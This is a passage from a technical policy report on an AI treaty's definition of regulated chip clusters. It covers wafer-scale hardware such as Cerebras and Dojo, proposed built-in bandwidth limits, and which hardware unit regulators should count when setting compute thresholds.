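The order's definition required both its location and network conditions, so an owner could avoid it by failing either one. The draft treaty requires only one of its three conditions, which makes its definition much harder to avoid by rewiring. Two wafers in the same building count as one cluster even if no cable joins them, and two in different buildings do if they share a single 100-gigabit link. The bandwidth test therefore adds almost nothing for racks and wafers inside a data center and matters mainly for equipment at separate sites.

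The draft would also forbid countries from dividing up or reassigning chips to get below the limit. Every 90 days, countries would have to register the chips in each covered cluster and how they are connected.

The wording still has gaps. Taken literally, "any set of AI chips" could include 17 unconnected H100s on different continents, which is clearly not the intention. The bandwidth condition does not specify which links to add up. Thirty computers, each with a 1 Gbit/s internet connection, would exceed 25 Gbit/s if the sum covers the whole group, but not if it covers each computer separately. The draft does not define "physically co-located" either. One of its examples, three eight-GPU H100 servers "residing in the same building", suggests that the building is the unit. If so, unrelated tenants in one data center could form a covered cluster without knowing it, because the definition does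 not mention ownership.

### Why the authors chose 16 H100s and 25 Gbit/s

The capacity limit follows from the treaty's limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, which reaches the supervised range, and two years to perform 10²⁴, which reaches the prohibited range.

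Cost was another consideration. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. The paper predicts that inspectors would find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but that sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. It describes its numbers as best guesses and says the limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents.

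The 2025 draft treaty uses a threshold of 25 Gbit/s because this is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so an ordinary household would not exceed it by accident. The networks that developers normally use for training are far faster.

### One wafer under the treaty

A single WSE-3 falls just below the limit, with an estimated dense 16-bit speed of 15.6 petaflops, equal to 15.8 H100s. The closeness is a coincidence, but it means a small error in the estimate could change the result. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that Cerebras has not disclosed a dense rate. The estimate implies a clock speed of about 1.085 gigahertz, and at 1.1 gigahertz the wafer would be over the limit.

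| Hardware | H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed | H100-equivalents by TPP |
|---|---|---|
| One WSE-3 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| One WSE-3 Turbo | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| GB200 tray (4 GPUs) | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 182 | 182 |
| Two Rubin GPUs | 8.1 | 17.7 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 291 | 637 |

The WSE-3 Turbo has almost twice the permitted capacity, so it matters whether one chip can count as "a set of chips". A set can have a single member in mathematics, but in everyday language the phrase suggests at least two chips. All the examples in the draft contain several chips: the GB200 NVL72, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a group of 32 Google processors, and "every supercomputer". An owner could argue that a single wafer is neither a set nor a network.

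The draft treaty's explanation suggests that a single chip above the capacity threshold should count as a cluster. According to that explanation, the definition relies on overall computing capacity because no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and hardware above the threshold requires monitoring if its owner could configure it for AI. Exempting a machine with the capacity of 32 H100s because it is one piece of silicon would defeat that purpose. Using the phrase "one or more AI chips" in the definition would make it explicit that such a machine is covered.

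The question matters only when a building holds a single wafer. Cerebras put two CS-3 systems in a rack, so one full rack is a covered cluster. In the CS-4, each of the three wafers sits in its own removable enclosure, according to Xie and colleagues. Each enclosure might be a separate chassis, but this makes no difference because the wafers are in the same place.

Single packages of ordinary size may soon raise the same problem. By TPP, a Rubin GPU equals 8.8 H100s, so two of them exceed the limit. If Nvidia's Rubin Ultra has twice the arithmetic speed of a Rubin, as the company announced in 2025, one package will equal 17.7 H100s and exceed the limit by itself.

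The draft's two measures of computing capacity can also give different results. For an H100, comparing by 16-bit speed or by TPP gives the same answer. Rubin is disproportionately fast with short numbers, so two Rubins are well below the limit by 16-bit speed but above it by TPP. The draft bases the total on "the sum of per-chip TPP", which suggests that the higher figure applies. Packaging doesn't affect this sum, so the WSE-3 would still equal 15.8 H100s if an official counted it as 84 dies.

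### The memory limit and other objections

The first version of the definition limited only computing capacity. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) pointed out that a developer might still train a model across many small sites, each below the limit. The treaty already prohibited this, but an inspector who found one site would have had trouble proving what it was for.

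The institute responded by adding the memory limit. According to its simulations, the limit nearly doubles the cost of such an operation and requires five times as many sites, which makes the operation easier to detect. These estimates extrapolate from published experiments to a scale that nobody has tried. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also recommends limits on memory and computing capacity, along with whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting.

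The new limit works well for GPUs, which carry a lot of memory, but poorly for wafers. A WSE-3 has 44 GB, so it takes 30 wafers to exceed 1,280 GB, and 30 wafers are as fast as 474 H100s. The draft refers to "accelerator memory", but the institute's explanation refers to "high-bandwidth memory" (HBM). The WSE-3 has no HBM, so under the second term no number of wafers would reach the limit.

But if the memory limit included memory in separate units, a single CS-3 could exceed it. Cerebras's MemoryX units store a model's parameters outside the wafer, and Xie and colleagues report that each CS-3 also comes with a server that has 6 terabytes of DRAM for storing the results of earlier tokens. The wafer can access this external memory much more slowly than its own, but can use it to work with models that would otherwise not fit. Counting only the wafer's own memory therefore underestimates what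 a single wafer can train.

A commenter on an online forum objected that the capacity limit was too low. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to repeat the largest training runs of the time, and those runs had not caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues are concerned about better algorithms, citing an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 2,000 years would shrink to less than one after seven years. The treaty would also restrict research on such algorithms, so the low limit is partly a safeguard in case that restriction fails.

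Another objection is that countries outside the treaty could continue to develop AI. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could detect and deter such projects. Whether a coalition would have that control depends on which countries join, and a better cluster definition would not change that.

The treaty's technical body could also limit "the bandwidth and latency between different chips" inside the monitored facilities, so that owners could run finished models but not train new ones. This could mean slowing down NVLink in an NVL72, but it would restrict only the external links of a Cerebras wafer, since the connections between the wafer's 84 dies do not run between different chips.

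## Proposals to build the bandwidth limit into the chip

The 2025 draft treaty would let inspectors limit the bandwidth between chips in monitored data centers. Cabling is easy to change, so some researchers want to put the limit into the chips themselves. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp of RAND, an American research organization, and several colleagues proposed the "fixed set", a group of AI chips that exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group.

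Nvidia met the 2022 export limit by selling chips with slower links to all other chips. A chip in a fixed set would keep full-speed links to the others in its set, so customers could still run large models on the set. Developers would lose speed only when they joined many sets into one training cluster.

### How a chip recognizes its group

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which Kulp co-wrote, describes the fixed set and a more flexible alternative. For a fixed set, the manufacturer would assemble the chips into a "pod" and authorize each chip to connect only to the others in the pod. A root of trust, a protected part of the hardware used to verify the rest, would secure this restriction. A chip would stop working if it detected altered firmware or an additional chip in the pod.

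The alternative is an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can exchange data with. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can change the cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, and two chips check each other's identity before they exchange data. A company that only runs finished models might get a cap of 72, while a laboratory with permission to train large models might get a cap of 10,000.

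It is less clear which component should enforce the limit. Chips and switches can identify the devices they are directly connected to, but they may lack information about the layout of the whole cluster. The paper suggests having each chip encrypt everything it sends. Only chips with the right key can read the data, so whoever hands out the keys decides which chips belong to the group, regardless of how they are cabled. Nvidia's H100 can already encrypt traffic on PCIe, the connection to its host processor, but NVLink would probably need similar encryption circuits. Manufacturers have another reason to add them, because encrypted links also protect a customer's model from theft.

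Fixed membership complicates repairs. Meta's training of Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Switches and cables caused 35 of them, according to *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026). If a chip in a fixed set fails, the others have to accept a replacement or continue without it. Kulp and his co-authors list secure replacement as an open question. Repairs are easier with an adjustable cap because any chip with a valid identity can take the failed chip's place.

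### Group size and outside speed

Kulp and his co-authors also left open the size of the group and the speed of its outside links. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal, which originated in a request for comment from the Bureau of Industry and Security, to allow less than 1 GB/s outside an authorized pod. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a far lower speed, 1 megabit per second, or 125 kilobytes per second (KB/s), in each direction for a group of 128 H100s.

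The lower figure is calculated for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Meta mostly trained it on groups of 128 H100s, with one copy of the model per group. After every training step, each group has to send a correction for every parameter and receive the average of all groups' corrections. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 810 GB in each direction. A step took 6.2 seconds, so each group needs 131 GB/s.

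The same group needs very little bandwidth to run the finished model. If it reads 40,000 tokens per second and each token takes 17 bits, it needs to receive only 85 KB/s, about 1.5 million times less than for training. Newer training methods narrow the gap, and the paper assumes that developers could reduce training traffic by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 megabytes per second (MB/s). A limit of 125 KB/s is enough for inference but makes training about 100 times slower even with this reduced traffic.

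By the same calculation, a limit of 1 GB/s looks weak, though its effect depends on whether it applies to each chip or to a whole group. With a per-chip limit, a group of 128 chips can send 128 GB/s in total, almost as much as ordinary training requires. With a per-group limit, ordinary training becomes about 130 times slower, but the reduced form needs only a small fraction of the limit.

A limit as low as 125 KB/s causes practical problems for honest users, since loading the 405-billion-parameter model into a group would take 75 days. The paper therefore suggests a physical switch that inspectors can watch and that occasionally permits full speed, such as once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, loading would take 16 seconds.

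### Prototypes and designs from 2026

No manufacturer sells a chip with a built-in bandwidth limit of this kind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that NVLink already provides fast links inside a pod, but that the enforced restriction on links outside the pod does not exist yet. More recent projects use software or network equipment, which can work with existing chips.

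*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports a test of the idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100s each. Software measured the traffic between the servers and raised an alarm when it exceeded 1 MB/s. Training runs on two small language models averaged 2 to 3 GB/s, while text answers from a finished model averaged around 10 KB/s. Image generation came closest to the threshold, with peaks of 700 KB/s.

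The experiment supports the claim that training and inference differ greatly in traffic, at least for standard methods on a small cluster. It provides little evidence about security, since the software runs on the owner's machines and a verifier would have to trust the owner's measurements. The threshold would also need to rise with the size of the group. The servers reached 700 KB/s while producing one image every two seconds, and a rack with 72 newer GPUs could produce far more.

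Sarbakysh and Moskvin also mention a 2026 prototype by Amodo that limits bandwidth at the tray level using data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. Such a limiter is separate from the host computer's main processor, but it handles only ordinary network traffic, so NVLink would need another control.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* treats each NVL72 rack as the group. A device at the rack's network connection would limit traffic to 1 gigabit per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. A router would send each user's request to a randomly chosen rack, so racks could not easily pass intermediate results to one another. The company has not built the system yet.

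| Proposal | Fast group | Limit outside the group | Limit per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for comment | Authorized pod | Less than 1 GB/s | Up to 1 GB/s |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 128 H100s | 125 KB/s | 1 KB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Server with two A100s | 1 MB/s | 500 KB/s |
| Lucid Computing | GB200 NVL72 rack | 125 MB/s | 1.7 MB/s |

The limits per chip differ by a factor of up to a million, partly because the chips differ in speed and in the kind of content they handle. Lucid Computing, for example, allows for racks that process many images. The limits also differ because Lucid Computing wants to prevent the training of models larger than any that exist today, while the limit of 125 KB/s is meant to slow the training of a model from 2024.

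### The mechanism on a rack, a tile and a wafer

Each GPU in an NVL72 rack could enforce membership by accepting data only from the other 71. The NVLink switches could also enforce it by forwarding data only between certain ports, which would let a regulator divide the rack into nine groups of eight GPUs. Data leaving the rack usually goes through separate network adapters, so these need a limit too. Without one, a GB200 rack could still send 3,600 GB/s to the rest of the data center.

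A group of 128 does not fit Nvidia's racks, because one rack has 72 GPUs and two have 144. It suits Huawei's CloudMatrix384 better, since the 384 processors would form three groups of 128, each filling four compute racks. A limit set as a fixed number of chips also allows more computing power with each generation. At 16-bit precision, a Vera Rubin rack is 1.6 times as fast as a GB200 rack with the same number of GPUs.

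The limit does not prevent training inside the group. At 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, a GB200 rack would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, twice the level above which the draft treaty bans training. The rack would take 44 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the 2023 US order required a report.

In Tesla's Dojo, the natural group is the tile. Data crossing a tile passes from one D1 die to the next, so a limit between neighboring dies would defeat the purpose of joining them. Tesla could instead put the control in the tile's 40 input/output dies. But the tile's DRAM is on interface cards beyond these dies, so a limit of 1 GB/s on all traffic there would cut the tile off from most of its memory. The group would therefore have to include the interface cards. Tiles in the middle of the system reach the cards through other tiles, so they could not form groups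 of their own.

A Cerebras wafer has no internal boundary at which a regulator could easily authenticate one part to another. Cerebras could put the control in the auxiliary chips that convert the wafer's signals to Ethernet, but this would limit only traffic at the wafer's edge. The 84 dies on the wafer would always form one group. A regulator could allow several wafers in a group but not less than one, so the wafer's designer sets the minimum group size.

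| System | Smallest practical group | H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed | Bandwidth leaving the group, one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | One GPU | 2.5 | 950 GB/s |
| Dojo | One tile with its interface cards | 9.1 | 18,000 GB/s (tile edge) |
| CS-3 | One WSE-3 | 15.8 | 150 GB/s |
| CS-4 | One WSE-3 Turbo | 31.6 | 300 GB/s |

These minimums are small compared with 128 H100s, so a regulator who accepts groups of that size could also accept single wafers. A GPU rack could meet a stricter cap of ten H100-equivalents per group with groups of up to three GPUs, but the cap would rule out every current Cerebras product.

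A limit at the group's edge would greatly slow training on a single wafer if the MemoryX unit, which stores the model's parameters, were outside the group. In the earlier example of a 13-billion-parameter model, weight streaming takes 0.35 seconds per training step at 150 GB/s and would take 52 seconds at 1 GB/s. If the group included MemoryX, the limit would not affect training on a single wafer.

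Inference is harder to accommodate on wafers because they have so little memory. Cerebras spreads a 70-billion-parameter model over four wafers, which pass 16 kilobytes between them for every token. Under a limit of 125 KB/s, the system could produce fewer than eight tokens per second for all its users combined, so the group would have to contain all the wafers that run one model. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, that is at least 20 wafers, which together have the arithmetic speed of 316 H100s and 0.88 TB of memory. A GB200 rack has slightly more than half the speed but 15 times the memory. A group just large enough to run a given model can therefore have much more computing power if it consists of wafers.

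### Training with less communication

The main technical objection is that progress in low-communication training could quickly erode the modest near-term benefits of fixed sets, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns. In one such method, DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for up to several hundred steps before the groups average their changes.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the method in July 2026 on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Their two servers exchanged updates every 500 steps over a 100-gigabit link. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, with bursts of 0.15 to 0.2 GB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin write that training continued to progress but give no figure for any loss in quality.

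Older experiments suggest that the loss in quality can grow with the interval between updates. In experiments summarized in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a model with 150 million parameters did about as well with 500 steps between updates as with ordinary training. A model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse with 125 steps, and worse still with 500. According to Lucid Computing, the training of INTELLECT-1, with about 10 billion parameters, used 400 times less traffic between copies of the model. All of these models are much smaller than today's largest, so the loss in quality at that scale is uncertain.

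One reply is to set the limit low enough to slow training methods such as DiLoCo too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's alarm detected their DiLoCo run because its bursts of traffic were far above 1 MB/s. Under a hard limit of 1 MB/s, sending one uncompressed update for the 8-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take more than four hours.

A second reply is that a model may be too large for one group. DiLoCo assumes that each group can hold a complete copy of the model and the other values needed for training. Lucid Computing considers a future model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times its estimate for the largest current ones. At eight bytes per parameter, training it would require 480 TB, the memory of 36 GB200 racks. Each rack would hold only some of the layers and have to pass intermediate results to the next.

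Those results are much larger than text. With a model width of 16,384 and two bytes per value, each token produces about 32 kilobytes at every boundary between racks on the forward pass, and the same amount again on the backward pass. Lucid Computing estimates that 36 racks could train on 432,000 tokens per second without a limit. To keep up, each rack would have to receive about 28 GB/s, which is 220 times the limit of 125 MB/s.

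Lucid Computing estimates that its complete design, including the random router, would make such a training run take at least 350 times as much GPU time. The figure comes from an AI-generated appendix, and no one has tested it on hardware. The calculation for the bandwidth limit alone is simple enough to check, but it applies only to models that don't fit in one rack. A GB200 rack has enough memory to train a model with about 1.7 trillion parameters at eight bytes each, not counting intermediate results. The memory argument doesn't apply to models of that size or smaller, so a bandwidth limit has to be effective against DiLoCo on its own. The company acknowledges that its design gives weaker guarantees for models smaller than the current frontier.

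Reinforcement learning, an important way of improving a model after the first stage of training, may be a more immediate gap. The model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Most of this work is inference, so the traffic may look much like that of a service for customers, and a limit designed around the first stage could miss it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether interconnect limits would prevent reinforcement learning.

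Developers also have legitimate reasons to reduce communication. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* examines whether European countries could train advanced models by combining data centers at different sites. It finds that this would help with power shortages and political coordination, but not with the lack of chips. Research on reducing communication will probably continue even if no one wants to evade a limit, and regulators would have to revise the permitted speed as the methods improve. They could do so fairly easily with an adjustable cap or network equipment, but not with a speed fixed at the factory.

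### Large groups for inference

Limits on group size can also harm ordinary use, especially of mixture-of-experts models like the one Huawei spread over 160 packages. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* adds that prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's text, involves large messages and needs high sustained bandwidth, much as training does.

Supporters of fixed sets reply that a set can be large enough for efficient inference and still far too small for frontier training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that the efficiency gains might extend to around 128 chips, while large training runs use thousands. But 128 is an estimate based on models from 2024. Huawei's experiment already used more packages than that, so a regulator would have to choose between allowing a larger set and accepting some loss of efficiency.

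The limit also interferes with services that divide inference between groups. If a Cerebras CS-4 was in one group and another company's accelerators processed questions for it in a different group, they would have to transfer the large cache over the slow links between them. The operator could put both machines in one group, but chips from different companies would then have to authenticate one another.

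Lucid Computing's design would require further changes because its racks could only answer requests. AI agents often search the web or run programs in the middle of a task, so separate computers would do that work and return the results to the racks as new requests. Lucid Computing considers this change manageable for standard services but much more disruptive for research, including work that requires direct access to the machines.

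### The cost of new hardware

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that it would take three to five years to build fixed sets into the chip and one to two years to put limits in network equipment. Older chips remain in use even after a new one goes on sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats this delay as a central unresolved problem.

Network equipment is faster to install than a limit built into the chip, but easier to remove. A country that left a treaty could quickly restore full bandwidth if the limit were in network equipment, but it would have to replace or modify chips with a built-in limit. Network equipment also requires cameras and regular inspections in every data center. Governments could begin with network equipment and require built-in controls in later chips, but they would have to pay for both.

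The cost of adding a limit would depend on the design. Nvidia would have to add controls to its GPUs or NVLink switches as well as to the external network. The manufacturer of a wafer or tile could redesign only the parts at its edge, because everything inside belongs to the same group. A limit would therefore probably be cheaper to add to wafer-scale products, although it would control less of their traffic.

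Manufacturers currently have little commercial reason to pay for any of this. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, suggests access to foreign markets as the incentive. The US government would tighten export controls on less secure chips but certify chips with suitable safeguards. The paper gives selling chips in fixed sets as one example. This could make the redesign worthwhile for Nvidia. A company that sells mainly within China would gain nothing, so limits on Chinese chips would depend on China's agreement.

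## Which unit to count: the same tests applied to each definition

Every limit on AI hardware applies to some unit, whether a government writes it into an export rule or a manufacturer builds it into the chip. A regulator can count dies, packages, wafers or modules that a factory joins permanently, machines, scale-up domains, sets of chips connected above a stated bandwidth, or sites. The three tests used here to compare these units are this report's own and do not come from any rule or paper:

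- Does the count stay the same when someone repackages equal hardware?
- Can an inspector establish the count?
- Does the unit spare small users?

### Seventy-two GPUs in four arrangements

Suppose four owners each have the arithmetic performance of 72 H100s. Scher and colleagues give one H100 a TPP of 15,824, so each owner has a total of 1,139,328. All bandwidths below are totals for both directions.

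- A university has 72 workstations in one building. Each has one GPU card and a 10-gigabit connection to the office network, which carries 2.5 GB/s.
- A cloud company has nine servers with eight GPUs each. A GPU has 900 GB/s of NVLink inside its server and a 400-gigabit adapter, or 100 GB/s, to the other servers.
- A laboratory has one rack laid out like an NVL72, in which NVLink connects all 72 GPUs at 900 GB/s each.
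- A second laboratory has a hypothetical wafer with 72 joined dies in eight rows of nine. Neighboring dies exchange 4,000 GB/s, as they do in Tesla's Dojo. This wafer would be more than twice as fast as Cerebras's WSE-3 Turbo.

The table shows the most arithmetic that falls inside a single unit, in H100-equivalents.

| Unit of count | 72 workstations | Nine servers | One rack | One wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
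| Die | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or 72 |
| Package | 1 | 1 | 1 | 72 |
| Wafer or module | 1 | 1 | 1 | 72 |
| Machine | 1 | 8 | 4 or 72 | 72 |
| Scale-up domain | 1 | 8 | 72 | 72 |
| Set connected above 500 GB/s | 1 | 8 | 72 | 72 |
| Set connected above 50 GB/s | 1 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Site | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |

Under the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, a rule that counts packages would cover only the wafer, and a rule that counts sites would cover all four owners. Only a rule that counts sets of hardware connected above 50 GB/s would cover the servers, the rack and the wafer but leave out the workstations. A regulator would want this result if the purpose is to find hardware that can train a large model with ordinary methods.

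### How each unit does on the three tests

Counting by die or by package spares small users, since a person who owns a few cards has no unit above the limit. But a manufacturer can change either count by merging or dividing silicon. Inspectors can count packages by looking at a circuit board, but they need factory records or X-rays to count the dies inside. A wafer or module is also easy to see, but the definition has to say what "permanently" means. If mounting packages on a shared circuit board counted as permanent, the eight GPUs in a server could count as one module.

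Machines are also visible, once the rule defines what counts as one. Without a definition, the rack's result varies by a factor of 18, depending on whether each tray or the whole rack counts as a machine.

The scale-up domain treats the rack and the wafer alike, which is an improvement. But it counts the nine servers as separate units, even though developers have trained many large models on clusters of this kind. *Wafer-scale Computing*, a 2023 survey, notes that Nvidia clusters usually have a "fat-tree" network, in which any node can reach any other at full bandwidth. The domain is therefore a good unit for a rule about tensor parallelism but a poor one for a rule about training capacity.

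Repackaging has almost no effect on a count by site, and large sites are easy to find from their size and electricity use. However, the university's workstations share a building, so the draft treaty would cover them even if nobody ever connected them for a joint calculation. Scher and colleagues suggest that owners of small clusters could move the hardware into a larger, monitored data center and use it remotely, and do not consider this overly onerous because cloud customers already work this way. But it would not work for a student who needs the workstation at a desk.

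A rule that counts by site must also define the site's boundary. The US definition of a supercomputer sets its boundary by volume, at 41,600 cubic feet, or a room of about 390 square meters with a three-meter ceiling. An owner could halve the computing capacity in any such volume by giving each rack twice as much space.

| Unit of count | Same count after repackaging | An inspector can establish it | Spares small users |
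|---|---|---|---|
| Die | No | With factory records or X-rays | Yes |
| Package | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wafer or module | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Machine | No | Only with a precise definition | Mostly |
| Scale-up domain | Partly | From wiring and switch settings | Mostly |
| Connected set | Yes, if the threshold suits the purpose | From a full network map | Yes |
| Site | Yes, within one site | Yes, for large sites | No |

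### An algorithm for connected sets

*Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) describes a cluster of accelerators as a graph, the mathematical term for a set of points joined by lines. A regulator could use the same description to decide which chips belong together:

1. Draw a point for every die and label it with the die's TPP. Draw a point with a TPP of zero for every switch.
2. Draw a line between any two points that have a direct link. Its weight is the bandwidth of that link, or the combined bandwidth if several cables join the same two points.
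3. Remove every line whose weight is at or below the threshold.
4. Start at any point and mark all the points that the remaining lines reach. They form one group. Repeat from an unmarked point until every point belongs to a group.
5. Add up the TPP in each group and compare it with the limit.

For the nine servers, we assume for now that each GPU's NVLink cables all lead to one switch in its server. At a threshold of 500 GB/s, the algorithm keeps the 900 GB/s lines to that switch and removes the 100 GB/s lines to the outside network. This leaves nine groups, each with a TPP of 126,592, which is half of the draft treaty's limit. At a threshold of 50 GB/s, it keeps every line and finds one group with a TPP of 1,139,328. The algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the number of points and lines, so an ordinary computer can run it for 100,000 GPUs.

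The method gives the wafer a TPP of 1,139,328 whether an inspector draws it as 72 points or as a single die, because lines of 4,000 GB/s join all 72 points into one group. The total would also be the same if the manufacturer cut the wafer apart and rejoined the dies in a tile, as long as the new links were above the threshold. It therefore no longer matters whether a wafer is legally one integrated circuit or many, a question that could decide the outcome for Cerebras's WSE-2 under the 2023 export rule. The inspector also doesn't have to measure anything inside the wafer, because no realistic threshold would be high enough to separate its dies.

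*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends separate limits for data entering and leaving a group, since a group that writes long answers can work with very little output bandwidth. A link that carries 400 gigabits per second inward but only 1 megabit per second outward has a combined rate of about 50 GB/s, yet it is almost useless for exchanging training updates. Weighting each link by twice the speed of its slower direction avoids overstating such links and makes no difference for ordinary links, which have the same speed in both directions.

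### Slow parallel links and changing networks

The algorithm fails when an owner replaces one fast link with many slow ones that lead to different switches. Existing products already split their bandwidth this way. In a GB200 NVL72, each GPU divides its 1,800 GB/s of NVLink among nine switch trays, so no link between a GPU and a tray carries more than 200 GB/s. At a threshold of 500 GB/s, the algorithm would remove all of these links and count 72 separate GPUs, although together they form one of the fastest scale-up domains on the market.

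Networks between racks are moving the same way. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* considers a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each with an 800-gigabit network interface. The fastest data-center switches have 64 ports at that speed, and three tiers of them can connect only about 65,000 GPUs. The paper proposes splitting each interface into eight 100-gigabit links, each leading to a separate network. The same switch then has 512 ports, so by simple arithmetic two tiers can connect 131,072 GPUs. OpenAI, which helped write the paper, also recommends the design because traffic can continue when a link or switch fails.

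Each GPU still has 800 gigabits per second in each direction, but no single link exceeds 100. None of the links between servers would therefore count under a per-link reading of the 2023 US order. OpenAI and its partners had good engineering reasons for the design, so a regulator could not treat it as a sign of evasion.

The wafer's outer edge raises the same problem. A CS-3 has twelve 100-gigabit ports that total 300 GB/s. If the inspector draws the wafer as one point and all twelve cables go to one switch, the line between them has a weight of 300. If the cables go to twelve switches, each line has a weight of 25.

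Reconfigurable networks cause a different error. An optical circuit switch uses small mirrors or similar parts to steer light from one fiber to another, so software can change which machines are directly connected. Suppose the cloud company connects its nine servers through such a switch. During an inspection, it joins them in four pairs and leaves one server alone. The largest group has 16 H100-equivalents, which is within a limit of 16. The company could then change the pairs every few minutes, so that within an hour data from any server could reach all the others.

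A rule could count every connection that the installed equipment can make, much as the 2022 export rule covered chips "programmable to have" a certain transfer rate. That would prevent the trick with the pairs, but it would overstate the bandwidth, because an optical switch cannot make all its possible connections at once. The same question arises with ordinary network switches, which have settings that isolate some ports from others.

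### The smallest division

A better measure adds up the bandwidth of parallel links before comparing it with a threshold. The inspector divides the system into two parts, adds up the bandwidth of all the links between them, and divides the total by the number of H100-equivalents in the smaller part. The system's score is the lowest result over all permitted divisions. If that score is below the threshold, the inspector treats the two parts that produced it as separate systems and tests each one again.

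Each part must contain at least a third of the arithmetic. Otherwise, an owner could attach one old GPU by a slow cable and present that cable as the system's weakest point.

The test also corrects an error in the opposite direction. If the cloud company joins its nine servers in a row, with a single 400-gigabit link between neighbors, the connected-set algorithm finds one group of 72 at a threshold of 50 GB/s. But only one link connects the first four servers to the other five, so the 32 GPUs in those four servers share 100 GB/s.

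| Arrangement | Set connected above 50 GB/s | Smallest division, per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 72 workstations | 1 | 2.5 GB/s |
| Nine servers in a row | 72 | 3 GB/s |
| Nine servers, full network | 72 | 100 GB/s |
| One rack | 72 | 900 GB/s |
| One wafer | 72 | 1,000 GB/s |

Splitting each server adapter into eight slower links would not change these scores, because the test adds the links together again.

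The next table applies the test to real systems, using TPP to convert them to H100-equivalents. "Inside" is the smallest division within one system, and "outside" is the bandwidth that leaves it. The WSE-3's inside figure uses the earlier rough estimate of 7 TB/s across the middle of the wafer. The Vera Rubin rack's inside figure uses Nvidia's revised NVLink speed of 3,000 GB/s per GPU; the 3,600 GB/s Nvidia first announced would give about 410.

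| System | Inside, per H100-equivalent | Outside, per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU H100 server | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s |
| GB200 NVL72 | 710 GB/s | 40 GB/s |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 340 GB/s | 51 GB/s |
| WSE-3 wafer | About 900 GB/s | 19 GB/s |
| Dojo tile | 5,500 GB/s | 3,900 GB/s |

Measured this way, the wafer scores about the same as a group of H100s on NVLink, despite its advertised 26.8 PB/s of internal bandwidth. It stands out for the drop in bandwidth at its edge, which is almost 50-fold, compared with 18-fold for the GB200 rack. The drop at the edge of a Dojo tile is so small that the tile is hardly a natural unit, and an inspector would have to count a system's connected tiles together.

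The three designs also differ in whether their connections can change after manufacture. Cerebras fixes the connections inside the wafer at the factory, so an inspector would need to check the design only once. Tesla fixed the connections inside each tile during packaging, but the number of tiles in a system could vary. Technicians can replace the switches and cables in a rack, so an inspector would have to check it again after changes.

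Dividing bandwidth by arithmetic performance also separates a Rubin GPU's links outside its rack, at 51 GB/s per H100-equivalent, from an H800's links inside its server, at 400 GB/s per H100-equivalent. No fixed bandwidth threshold can classify both correctly. A threshold of 200 GB/s per H100-equivalent would correctly separate internal from external links for every system in the table except the tile.

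It would still be the wrong threshold for finding training clusters, because it would treat the nine servers as nine systems. A threshold of 10 GB/s would join the servers, and would also join a group of CS-3s, but would leave the workstations separate. Low-communication training may eventually make even the workstations' links sufficient for some large runs, which no calculation based on the wiring can prevent.

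The test is harder to carry out than the connected-set algorithm because no known method quickly finds the weakest balanced division of every large network. A regulator can avoid most of this difficulty by presuming that everything at a site is connected and letting the owner propose a division. The inspector then only has to add up the links that cross the division.

### Total throughput with no interconnect test

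The simplest policy limits only arithmetic and ignores links. The US government has followed it for chips since 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped interconnect bandwidth as a criterion. Scher and colleagues also use arithmetic as their main measure of computing capacity. They acknowledge that other properties, such as high-bandwidth memory, matter in training, but argue that operations per second matter more.

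The best argument for this policy is that a sum of TPP does not depend on where one product ends and another begins. All four owners have a total TPP of 1,139,328, which a customs officer can calculate from a list of parts. Nobody has to decide whether a backplane is internal, whether a tray is a machine, or whether eight slow cables are equivalent to one fast one. Manufacturers also gain nothing by slowing their chips' links, which Nvidia did for the H800.

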